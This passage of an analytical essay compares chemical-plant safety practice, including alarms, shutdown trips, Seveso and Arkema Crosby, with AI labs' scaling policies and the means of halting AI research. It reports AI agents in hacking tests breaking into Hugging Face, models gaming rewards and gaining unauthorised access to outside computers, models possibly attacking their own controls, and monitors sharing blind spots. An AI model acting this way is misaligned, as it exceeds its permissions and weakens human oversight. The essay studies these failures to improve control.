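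Anthropic's threshold is an alarm by the CCPS definition. Crossing it calls for attention, better protection and more reporting, but the people in charge still decide what to do. METR's view that the risk in July was low suggests that an alarm was the right response at the time. However, the policy lacks a higher threshold that triggers a fixed response without further discussion.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

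OpenAI has a limit closer to the CCPS definition. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and the company must then have stronger security in place. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI then halts further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

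The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The first applies when the use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The second applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Both companies may have changed the wording since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical") | Google DeepMind (first level) |
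|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at the limit | twice the fastest earlier pace | five times the pace of 2024, for several months | about twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 |
| Who reads the gauge | the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | internal review bodies |
| Response fixed beforehand? | partly: security, logging, reports and review | yes: a halt, until the company has defined adequate safeguards | partly: recommended security, and a safety argument before large-scale internal use |

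In all three companies, the people who read the measurements work for the company that the response would hurt. METR's review shows that an outsider with access can challenge their reading, though the redactions limit what the outsider can tell the public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. Such disclosure depends on the company's continued goodwill, whereas a chemical plant doesn't rely on its operators to volunteer pressure readings.

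OpenAI's halt is the firmest response, but it may come very late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace before the pace-based threshold is met. The alternative threshold, an AI that is a superhuman research scientist, might be met sooner, but someone would have to recognise that an AI had reached that level. OpenAI also decides when the halt ends, because it defines which safeguards are adequate.

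Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a limit by working backwards from the time available. Its evaluators run early-warning tests and try to set the alert threshold low enough that a model can't go from below it to the real limit between one round of tests and the next. The company draws up a response plan after an alert. A chemical plant would need the plan first, because no one can know how early the alert must come without it.

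METR's work at Anthropic allows a rough version of that calculation for outside review. It took 85 days from the first day at the company to publication. Suppose a laboratory used to produce a new generation of models every six months. At 2.1 times that pace, a new generation arrives about every 85 days, so the models such a review describes have been overtaken by the time it comes out. Even if nobody knows at what pace AI research becomes dangerous, a limit near a doubling makes some sense, because above it thorough outside review in its present form no longer keeps up.

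Anthropic's deadlines are shorter. It allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and it asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report. These deadlines are useful, but the first starts only once the company has made its determination, which was the slowest step in 2026.

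### The case for judgement

Anthropic used to have something more like a safe operating limit. Its earlier policy was to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In February 2026 it replaced this with more flexible responses. One executive justified the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

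Anthropic argues in its policy that the danger to society depends on every developer. If careful developers pause, it argues, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found that fixing a list of controls for future systems was too rigid, and that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

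*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, concedes that people have reason to fear vague policies, which leave companies room to rationalize their decisions. But AI changes fast, and a rule written two years ago may now require something pointless or harmful. The post argues that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every policy hard to change. It also points out that the old commitments were never as firm as they looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them if others didn't follow.

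Critics question whether Anthropic can be trusted. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far the company broke its promises, and how much it had already benefited from people believing them. Trust matters for any future limit because a fixed response only changes behaviour if staff, competitors and governments expect the company to carry it out.

Competition is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against having any fixed response, since the response could be small. A laboratory could decide now that if any estimate of its pace passes 1.54, it will add no new model to the research until an outside reviewer has reported or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first. A false alarm would then delay a new model by at most 30 days. A company might accept that even in a race, particularly Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September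 2026 for the industry to slow down.

The objection that we don't know enough to set a limit is harder to answer. The makers of Reactor 6 could calculate how much pressure its steel would bear. Nobody can do that for the pace of AI research, so any number is partly arbitrary, and a company that stopped at 2 might stop too early or far too late. But plant engineers also leave plenty of room for judgement. Operators may try whatever they think will work below the safe operating limit, and they lose that freedom only above it, where there is too little time to find out whether they are right.

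Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding responses. The share of research that AI does with only light supervision would suit an early threshold, because the company can measure it every week. A later threshold could use the overall pace, with a margin for error and a response the board has approved in advance. Staff would need to practise that response, because having a written one was not enough for the operators in Louisville.

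## Making an emergency shutdown reliable

A plant relies on its automatic trip where people would be too slow to carry out a written response. The trip can also fail, so engineers calculate how likely it is to be out of order when needed. They also check whether the event that makes the trip necessary could disable it.

### Sensor, logic and valve

The international standard IEC 61511 calls such a trip a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures the temperature or pressure, a logic solver (usually a small dedicated computer) compares the reading with the trip setting, and a final element, most often a valve, carries out the shutdown. In a semibatch reactor, for example, the valve would close the feed line. According to *IEC 61511:2016*, a reference page on the standard, each safety function needs a defined safe state, a reliability target and a fixed interval between tests.

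These parts are separate from the computer that runs the plant from day to day, because a fault in that computer may start the emergency. In Louisville, a trip would have failed along with the normal controls if it had relied on the vent valve that stuck.

Engineers also design the parts to fail safely. Compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, so the spring closes the valve if the air supply, the power or the signal fails. These faults stop production unnecessarily, which is expensive but safe. The dangerous faults leave the valve stuck open. An open valve looks normal while the plant is running, so nobody notices the fault until a test or an emergency.

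### The chance of failure on demand

Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate λ and a technician tests the valve at intervals of T. On average a fault begins halfway between two tests and lasts until the next one. The average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the valve is out of order when the plant needs it, is therefore

PFDavg = λ · T / 2

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, gives the example of a valve that develops 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. If the valve is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, its PFDavg is 0.0092, so it would fail in about one of every 109 emergencies. Testing it twice a year would halve the PFDavg.

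The standards sort shutdowns into safety integrity levels (SILs). Process plants in practice use only the first three.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | How much rarer the shutdown makes the accident |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

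A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole shutdown. The failure probabilities of the sensor, logic and valve add up, because a fault in any one of them is enough to make the shutdown fail. The valve above would only just reach SIL 2 by itself, which leaves almost no allowance for sensor failure.

The simple formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. A technician who closes the valve, times it and inspects it, but doesn't check it for leaks, finds about 85% of them. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, gives a formula for this case:

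PFDavg = C · λ · T / 2 + (1 − C) · λ · L / 2

C is the share of faults that the test finds, and L is the valve's working life. If the valve stays in service for ten years, its PFDavg rises to 0.022, or about 1 in 46, and the valve drops to SIL 1. The 15% of faults that the yearly test misses account for nearly two-thirds of that PFDavg.

### Multiplying the layers

The automatic shutdown is one of several layers of protection. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* puts the design of the process first, then the normal control system, alarms and operators, safety instrumented systems, mechanical protection, and finally the emergency services. Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how well these layers work together by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each layer fails.

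Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with it one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one runaway in 10,000 years. A company with 1,000 such reactors should still expect one every ten years, so it might add a second trip. How much this helps depends on whether the two trips fail for separate reasons.

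| Arrangement | Chance that the trips fail | One runaway in |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years |
| Two independent trips | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000,000 years |
| Two trips that share a tenth of their failures | about 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 years |
| Three trips that share a tenth of their failures | about 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 years |

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards at once. A technician may set both sensors wrongly, or the same dirt may jam both valves. If each trip fails 0.01 of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, shared failures disable both trips 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, over ten times as often as separate faults do. A third trip of the same kind adds almost no protection, because the shared failures would disable it too.

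The operator may depend on the trip's equipment too. Suppose the operator's alarm uses the same thermometer as a single trip, and that thermometer causes half of the trip's failures. Whenever it fails, the operator gets no alarm either. The estimated time between runaways then falls from 10,000 years to about 1,800, although every part is as reliable as before.

The 61508 Association works through an example of a complete shutdown system with three sensors, duplicated logic and two valves. It assumes that a tenth of sensor and valve failures are shared, which is at the cautious end of what engineers use. The system fails about once in 777 emergencies, and the valves account for four-fifths of those failures. Allowing for imperfect tests and a larger shared fraction among the sensors raises the failure rate to once in 295 emergencies.

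CCPS therefore lets engineers count a safeguard as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, it does not depend on the initial fault or on another layer, and someone can check how reliable it is.

### Flooding at Arkema Crosby

Arkema, a chemical company, stored organic peroxides at its plant in Crosby, Texas. Some of them needed constant refrigeration, because above a certain temperature they decompose faster and faster and can catch fire. The CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) describes how, in 2013, a company team analysed the risk of a power cut. The team rated the risk without safeguards as intolerable, then credited the safeguards with reducing it. It gave two credits for emergency generators, one for a liquid nitrogen system, and one for the ability to move the peroxides to another cold building or a refrigerated trailer.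 If each credit stood for the customary factor of ten, these safeguards were supposed to make an accident 10,000 times less likely. The team's report, which did not mention flooding, rated the remaining risk as tolerable and recommended nothing further.

In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant and removed one means of refrigeration after another.

| Means of refrigeration | What the water did |
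|---|---|
| Mains power to seven cold warehouses | workers switched off six as the water rose, and it reached the main transformers at about 2 am on 28 August |
| Emergency generators | they started automatically, but the rising water forced workers to turn them off |
| Liquid nitrogen | the piping flooded |
| Nine refrigerated trailers | forklifts and trucks broke down in the water, which stranded three trailers on low ground and began to enter their fuel tanks |

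Workers moved the last 2,160 containers by hand, with the water around the warehouses about chest-high. Emergency services evacuated the workers on 29 August. One stranded trailer burned on 31 August and the other two the next day. Smoke and fumes led 21 people to seek medical attention, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week. Nobody could safely check the contents of the six trailers on higher ground, so emergency crews deliberately burned them on 3 September, although they were probably still cold. The three trailers that failed were the same kind of equipment, and they failed because they were on lower ground.

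Arkema called the flooding "unprecedented", according to Good Morning America. Its depth was unprecedented, since long-serving employees remembered at most two feet of water and Harvey brought over five feet to parts of the site. But the nearest river gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994, and in 2016 the company's insurer had identified the flood risk in a report that hardly anyone at the plant seems to have known about.

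The CSB believes the safeguards would probably have withstood a 100-year flood, so the analysis was reasonable for ordinary power cuts. Arkema's rules also forbade counting a safeguard that the initial event could disable, but the team left out the event that disabled all of them.

### The steps needed to halt AI research

For an AI laboratory to halt research in an emergency, all of the following have to happen:

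1. A monitor or a measurement of the pace of research reveals the problem.
2. The alert reaches someone on duty.
3. That person recognises that it is serious.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the work decides to do so.
5. A tool finds all the relevant computing jobs and ends them.
6. Neither an AI agent nor an employee starts them again.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies experimenting with "layers of defenses" that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down their resources. In layer-of-protection terms, detecting and stopping are parts of one layer, just as a sensor and the valve it triggers are. If each of the six steps works nine times in ten, the shutdown works only 53% of the time. The shutdown would reach SIL 2 only if each step failed no more than about once in 600 emergencies.

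The best-documented real case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Testing continued until 20 July, apart from a short interruption early that month. In June, the first two steps worked but the third failed.

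The fifth step was also slow. OpenAI stopped the active tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the family, which it had missed. OpenAI probably spent some of those nine days deciding how much to stop, so they don't measure only how fast the tools work.

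OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, uncertainty let the test continue, but under the new rule it should stop the work, much as a spring closes a valve when the air supply fails. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report leaves it to the staff. OpenAI was still building a way to end tests when nobody responds, and a tool to halt them across the company. In early September, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

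Hardware could be designed to fail safely in the same way. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only while they hold a valid authorisation. A laboratory could try a software version now by giving each research job a permit that expires after a day unless a person renews it. The safeguard would be lost if people automated the renewals.

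### Which steps are independent

Rapid progress in AI could make these steps fail together, as flooding did to the safeguards at Crosby. A halt would be most urgent if research suddenly accelerated, but the agents would then be more capable, stopping would cost the company more, and the staff would have more work to understand. An audit that rated each step under ordinary conditions would miss the risk of them failing together, as Arkema's did.

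Laboratories often build monitors from the same models that the monitors watch, so a gap in training may lead an agent to do something harmful and the monitor to overlook it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory had solved monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Adding a second monitor from the same model family would be like adding a second trip to a reactor that shares many of the first trip's failures. A model from another developer would share fewer of them. A simple meter that shows how much power the research chips draw would share fewer still, although it can't distinguish harmful work from useful work.

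OpenAI's report calls for overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit harm, and warns that models may attack the controls themselves. This is a harder problem than common-cause failure in a plant, such as a flood that disables several safeguards at once, because a model could search for the weakest safeguard. Yet OpenAI also plans to test those controls with its own models, so the tests could miss the same problems the controls miss.

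The people who decide on a shutdown also have a common interest. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for trillion-dollar stock-market listings when they paused some training in the summer of 2026, and that both risked losing customers to a faster rival. If an on-call engineer, a research director and the chief executive all own shares in the company, requiring approval from all three adds little independence.

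This pressure doesn't always favour continuing. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. He also expects market pressure to affect how long such efforts last. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit helps because it leaves less to decide at the time, but it would be stronger if someone with no stake in the company could also order the stop.

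### Staff who no longer understand the work

The third step depends on people who know what the AI systems are doing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. It quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

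Their own evidence comes from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Taken together, these figures roughly suggest that reviewers wrote as many comments as before, or slightly more, across almost three times as much code. The share of changes without detected AI use that got a formal review stayed at about 80%, so a company that counted only approvals would have seen no decline for those changes. Comments are an imperfect measure because cleaner code needs fewer of them, and practice inside the leading laboratories may differ.

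Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether staff understand their work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes, to explain the design, the code and the results without using AI to produce answers. The staff wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody fully can. If they failed, the laboratory would pause the release of anything that depended on the work, including for internal use, until they had filled the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.

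If staff fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

These audits resemble scheduled valve tests, except that they cover only a sample. In a laboratory that produced 500 pieces of work a quarter, 17 audits would cover about 3% of them. That is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding but gives little information about any one team. A team also passes if its members can answer the questions collectively, so the person who gets an alert at night may not know the answers. Auditors could check for this by asking the on-call staff how they would stop the work and what else would stop with it.

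No laboratory has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial without binding consequences. This would help settle how to grade the oral exam, but it wouldn't show whether a company would hold back a release because its staff had failed.

### Rehearsing the stop

There is no public record of an AI laboratory rehearsing a halt to its research. The closest evidence comes from real pauses, most of which were partial and unhurried.

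Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several interruptions to the company's work. In February the company discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers during security tests. So Anthropic can stop parts of its work and accept the delay. But these interruptions don't show how quickly it could stop everything, or whether it could do so if agents tried to continue.

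Anthropic also admits that in the security tests it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It has since added an automatic trip, which blocks an action that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The trip works on one task at a time.

An outside order has come closer to a timed emergency. oracore.dev's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* relays a New York Times report from June 2026 that the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI. But that AI was a customer product, which a laboratory can withdraw while continuing its research.

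Early in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents running without permission could not withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut them down. This gives some reassurance, but METR expected it to become less certain within months, and it based the judgement on what the agents could do, not on a timed shutdown.

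Most testing so far has focused on the sensors. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, and OpenAI is adding automated checks of its own. In the 61508 Association's example, however, the valves caused most of the failures. The equivalent of the valves in AI research is the tools that end jobs and the people who use them.

Those tools need frequent tests, because research systems change all the time. Suppose a change silently breaks the stopping tool once every two years on average. By the formula for valves, the tool would be out of order about 25% of the time with yearly tests, 2% with monthly tests and 0.5% with weekly tests. Of these schedules, only weekly testing would bring the tool within the SIL 2 range.

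The laboratory could run a small drill by sending the on-call staff an unannounced test alert about one group of machines and timing how long they take to stop all the work on it. Stopping a tenth of research compute for an hour each month would reduce the year's total by about 0.014%, plus the time lost to restarting. Someone would then have to confirm from the chips' power use that the work had ended, because checking only that the command went out would be like testing a valve without checking it for leaks. They would also have to look for copies running elsewhere, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July.

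## Stopping the process in a safe state

A shutdown can work as designed and still leave a vessel full of hot, half-reacted chemicals. Engineers therefore plan both how to stop a reaction and what state the vessel will be in afterward. They have six main methods for stopping a reaction, and most become useless well before the runaway peaks.

### How late is too late

Suppose 8 tonnes of the mixture from the earlier worked example half fill a 16 m³ reactor, and a cooling failure has let the temperature reach 180 °C. The intended reaction is over, but the product is decomposing and giving off 53 W/kg of heat, so the runaway will peak in about 11 minutes.

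| Method | What it needs | Latest useful moment in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed | a valve that closes | already past, because all the reactant is inside |
| Full cooling | coolant and stirring | 182 °C, after little more than a minute |
| Cold quench | a tank of cold solvent, free space and mixing | 190 °C, after nearly 5 minutes |
| Inhibitor | a chain reaction and fast mixing | not applicable to this decomposition |
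| Dumping | a clear outlet and an empty vessel below | after about 6 minutes |
| Emergency venting | a large enough opening and a safe place for the contents | fixed by the pressure at which the vent opens |

Cooling has a deadline because heat production rises faster with temperature than heat removal does. Suppose 15 m² of wall touches the liquid, each square metre transfers 200 W per degree of difference between liquid and coolant, and the coolant is at 20 °C. At 180 °C the wall removes 480 kW and the decomposition produces about 424 kW, so full cooling would still lower the temperature. At 185 °C the wall removes 495 kW and the decomposition produces about 566 kW. The two rates are equal at about 182 °C, the upper crossing on Semenov's graph. If the stirrer has stopped as well, only the liquid near the wall cools and the deadline comes sooner.

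A quench cools the mixture by adding cold solvent, so it doesn't depend on heat transfer through the reactor wall. Eight tonnes of similar solvent at 20 °C would cool the mixture from 190 °C to 105 °C. Dilution also halves the heat released per kilogram, so the decomposition would then take about two days to peak instead of one. But a reactor that is 80% full only has room for solvent equal to a quarter of its contents, which would cool it from 180 to 148 °C and delay the peak by less than an hour and a half. Engineers often place the quench tank above the reactor so that it can drain by gravity during a power cut.

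Inhibitors suit free-radical polymerisations, in which reactive fragments add small molecules one after another to a growing chain. Polymerising acrylic acid releases 1,075 kJ/kg, according to Maestri and colleagues, enough to heat the pure acid by roughly 500 K. A quench would have to absorb that heat, whereas an inhibitor prevents its release. A small dose is enough because each inhibitor molecule can end a chain that would have consumed thousands more of the small molecules.

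However, the dose must spread through the whole vessel within minutes, and a polymerising liquid thickens as it reacts. If the power has failed, plants can force the inhibitor in with compressed nitrogen and use the bubbles for mixing. But nitrogen drives out dissolved oxygen, which MEHQ, a common inhibitor for storing acrylic acid, needs to work. Phenothiazine works without oxygen, so it is a better choice for emergencies.

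Dumping means opening the bottom of the reactor and letting the contents run into a larger vessel, usually one that already holds cold liquid. Eight cubic metres would take about four minutes to drain by gravity through a 150 mm outlet, and nearly ten through a 100 mm one. With the smaller outlet, operators would have to start draining almost as soon as the mixture reached 180 °C. Maestri and colleagues reserve this method for the most critical cases, where the reaction needs a space open enough for it to peak without creating dangerous pressure. They also warn that their early-warning signal can't be the basis of a plant's safety if too little time separates the start of the reaction from its peak.

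Ampelli and colleagues note that laboratory analysis of a sample takes too long for a fast runaway, so operators can't wait for the results to choose between these methods. They have to choose beforehand and install the tanks, pipes and valves.

### Sizing an emergency vent

If everything else fails, a relief valve or bursting disc lets the contents out before the vessel bursts. It needs no operator or electricity, but it has to be large enough for a mixture of liquid and vapour. In a boiling reactor, as in a shaken bottle of soda, bubbles lift the liquid into the vent, and the heavy mixture blocks the way for vapour. Until the 1970s designers often assumed that only gas or vapour would leave. The Design Institute for Emergency Relief Systems (DIERS), a research programme that the AIChE set up in 1976, developed methods for this two-phase flow.

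The first step in the DIERS method is to identify what produces the pressure. In a vapour system, it is boiling solvent. Once the vent opens, evaporation removes heat and can hold the temperature nearly steady, which engineers call tempering. In a gassy system, the reaction makes a permanent gas such as nitrogen or carbon dioxide. Venting then relieves the pressure without cooling the liquid, and the reaction keeps accelerating. A hybrid system produces both vapour and gas, and engineers have to test whether it boils enough to temper.

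For a tempered system, a standard formula gives the flow that the vent must carry:

W = m · q / [√(V · h / (m · v)) + √(cp · ΔT)]²

Here m is the mass in the vessel, q the average heat release per kilogram, V the volume of the vessel, h the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of solvent, and v the volume that a kilogram gains when it evaporates. ΔT is how much further the mixture may warm after the vent opens. The vent area is W divided by the flow that a square metre of opening can pass.

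Suppose the solvent in the example is toluene and the vent opens at 150 °C, when the decomposition releases about 8 W/kg. If the pressure must not rise any further, the vent must carry about 13 kg a second, which requires an opening 8 cm across even without friction. If the vessel can withstand the pressure from another 10 K of heating, 2 kg a second is enough, and the opening need only be 3 cm across. A designer who assumed that only vapour escapes would fit an opening less than 2 cm across.

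A vent that opened at 180 °C would have to carry about 50 kg a second to keep the temperature from rising further, because the decomposition is much faster at that temperature. For the same reason, T2's rupture disc would probably have worked only if it had been set to burst at a much lower pressure.

For a gassy system, the designer needs the peak rate of gas production, Qg, in cubic metres per second at the venting pressure. If the vessel's contents leave as an even mixture of gas and liquid,

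W = Qg · m / V

If a runaway with the activation energy in the example peaked at 250 °C with half of the material left, the reaction would be going over 100 times as fast as at 150 °C. A vent big enough for that may be impractical, in which case the plant has to stop the reaction earlier or change the process.

### The weekend at Seveso

The vent at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan, probably kept the reactor from bursting, but it also spread the reactor's contents over the neighbouring town of Seveso. ICMESA belonged to Givaudan, which also owned the Louisville caramel plant when it exploded in 2024. The Meda plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient in disinfectants and weedkillers, by heating tetrachlorobenzene with caustic soda in ethylene glycol.

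Operators normally finished a batch by distilling off about half of the glycol and then adding water, which cooled the mixture. At about 5 am on Saturday 10 July 1976, as the plant was closing for the weekend, the night shift stopped the distillation with only about 15% of the glycol removed. They turned off the steam, switched off the stirrer about 15 minutes later, and left without adding the water. The last recorded temperature was 158 °C.

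This looked safe because, according to the tests known at the time, violent decomposition began at about 230 °C. The bursting disc gave way at 12:37 pm, about seven and a half hours after the operators stopped the batch, and a cloud poured from the roof for about 20 minutes. The disc was meant to protect the vessel when operators emptied it with compressed air, and the pipe behind it led straight outdoors, without a tank to catch the contents.

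In 1981 the engineer T. G. Theofanous proposed an explanation that is now widely accepted. The heating steam came from the exhaust of a turbine. As the rest of the site shut down, the load on the turbine fell and the steam rose from its usual 190 °C to perhaps 300 °C. The steam heated the reactor wall above the liquid. Once the stirrer stopped, heat from the wall collected in the top layer of the mixture instead of spreading through the whole batch. Later tests found that the mixture starts to release heat slowly at about 180 °C, and this release needed only a few hours to bring the top layer to the violent reaction.

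The cloud carried a kilogram or more of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product that forms faster at high temperatures. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. About 3,300 animals died, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands more to keep dioxin out of food. The evacuation of over 700 people did not begin until two weeks later. European law on major industrial accidents is still named after the town.

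The operators had stopped heating, distilling and stirring. This was dangerous, though it looks cautious, because the mixture still held most of its chemical energy and nobody was measuring or cooling it. Either stirring for longer or adding the water would probably have prevented the accident.

Engineers can check part of this in advance. The mixture in the worked example would have to be below about 94 °C to sit safely without cooling for a 60-hour weekend, or below 86 °C with a safety factor of two on the time. But that calculation assumes that the mixture has an even temperature and that no heat enters from outside. Both assumptions were false at Seveso, so a plan for a safe stop also has to cover what surrounds the vessel and who keeps watching it.

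### Which stops interrupt the AI research loop

AI companies use the word "pause" for several different measures. The table compares how these measures affect software progress at a laboratory where AI has raised research labour tenfold. It uses the earlier formula with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and two values of σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

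| What the laboratory stops | What continues | Progress left at σ = 1 | Progress left at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | all internal research | 100% | 100% |
| Using AI for research | research by people | 28% | 50% |
| Half of research compute | AI and human labour | 73% | 53% |
| Training new models | experiments and new ideas | 100%, but few gains reach a model | 100%, but few gains reach a model |

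Withholding a model's release doesn't stop AI-driven AI research. It could speed that research up if chips that would have served customers are used for experiments instead. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The decision protected customers, but it didn't in itself prevent OpenAI's researchers from using the model, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

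OpenAI has a separate barrier for internal use. When it introduced the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it described an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether GPT-6.1 failed that evaluation too. If it did, OpenAI lost the use of the model as an assistant in its AI research.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people who know the internal debates. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. For AI research this could be the worst of the options, because outsiders would see least of the most capable systems' work. Anthropic seems to accept part of this point, as a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model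 internal doesn't make it safe". Claude already leads research at the company, and none of that research requires a public release.

Stopping internal use of the models breaks the loop most directly. People would still improve the models, but better models would no longer speed up the research. However, staff may no longer understand the work well enough to take it over, as the evidence on code review suggests.

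Stopping training instead breaks the link between new ideas and better models, but only if the stop covers every kind of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which predict text equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, so the whole difference arose after pretraining. Even a ban on both kinds of training would leave researchers free to give existing models better tools and instructions.

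### How deep a cut in compute

A cut in research compute is easier to adjust than a complete stop. To halve software progress at σ = 1, the laboratory has to find the level C, as a fraction of today's compute, at which

C^0.45 = 0.5

The answer is 0.21, so it must cut research compute by 79%. This result doesn't depend on how much AI has raised labour.

If labour and compute are strong complements, a smaller cut in compute is enough to halve the pace of progress. At σ = 0.5, with labour at ten times its pre-AI level, progress is 1 / (0.055 + 0.45/C) times the pace before AI, where C is compute relative to today's level. This equals 1.98 at today's compute (C = 1) and halves at C = 0.47, a cut of about 53%.

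| σ | Cut that halves software progress, with a labour uplift of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | impossible |

At σ = 2, research would continue at 63% of its earlier pace under the formula, even with no research compute. That can't be literally true, since nobody can test an idea about training without a computer, but it does mean a monitor should find out how easily labour replaces compute before relying on a compute cut.

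The weights also come from a rough model. METR (2026) guessed in July that Anthropic's overall pace of research would double when its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is 2.0. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures are guesses.

Returning to the pace before AI would require cutting research compute by 94% at σ = 1, but by only 52% at σ = 0.5. The cut would also have to deepen as AI improved. If AI labour doubled again, the laboratory would have to give up another 57% of its remaining research compute to stay at half the pace at σ = 1, but only about 3% at σ = 0.5.

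Tadepalli concludes that the importance of compute favours regulations that restrict it. If labour can't easily replace compute, the argument is sound and a moderate cut would achieve a lot. Someone would still have to check that a promised cut had happened. They could use the snapshot Anthropic publishes of how it divides its computing power, because Anthropic expects those figures to shift if companies agree to slow down.

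None of these cuts alone would halve overall progress, because larger training runs also improve models. A laboratory that wanted to halve progress would also have to slow the growth of its training runs.

### What a pause leaves behind

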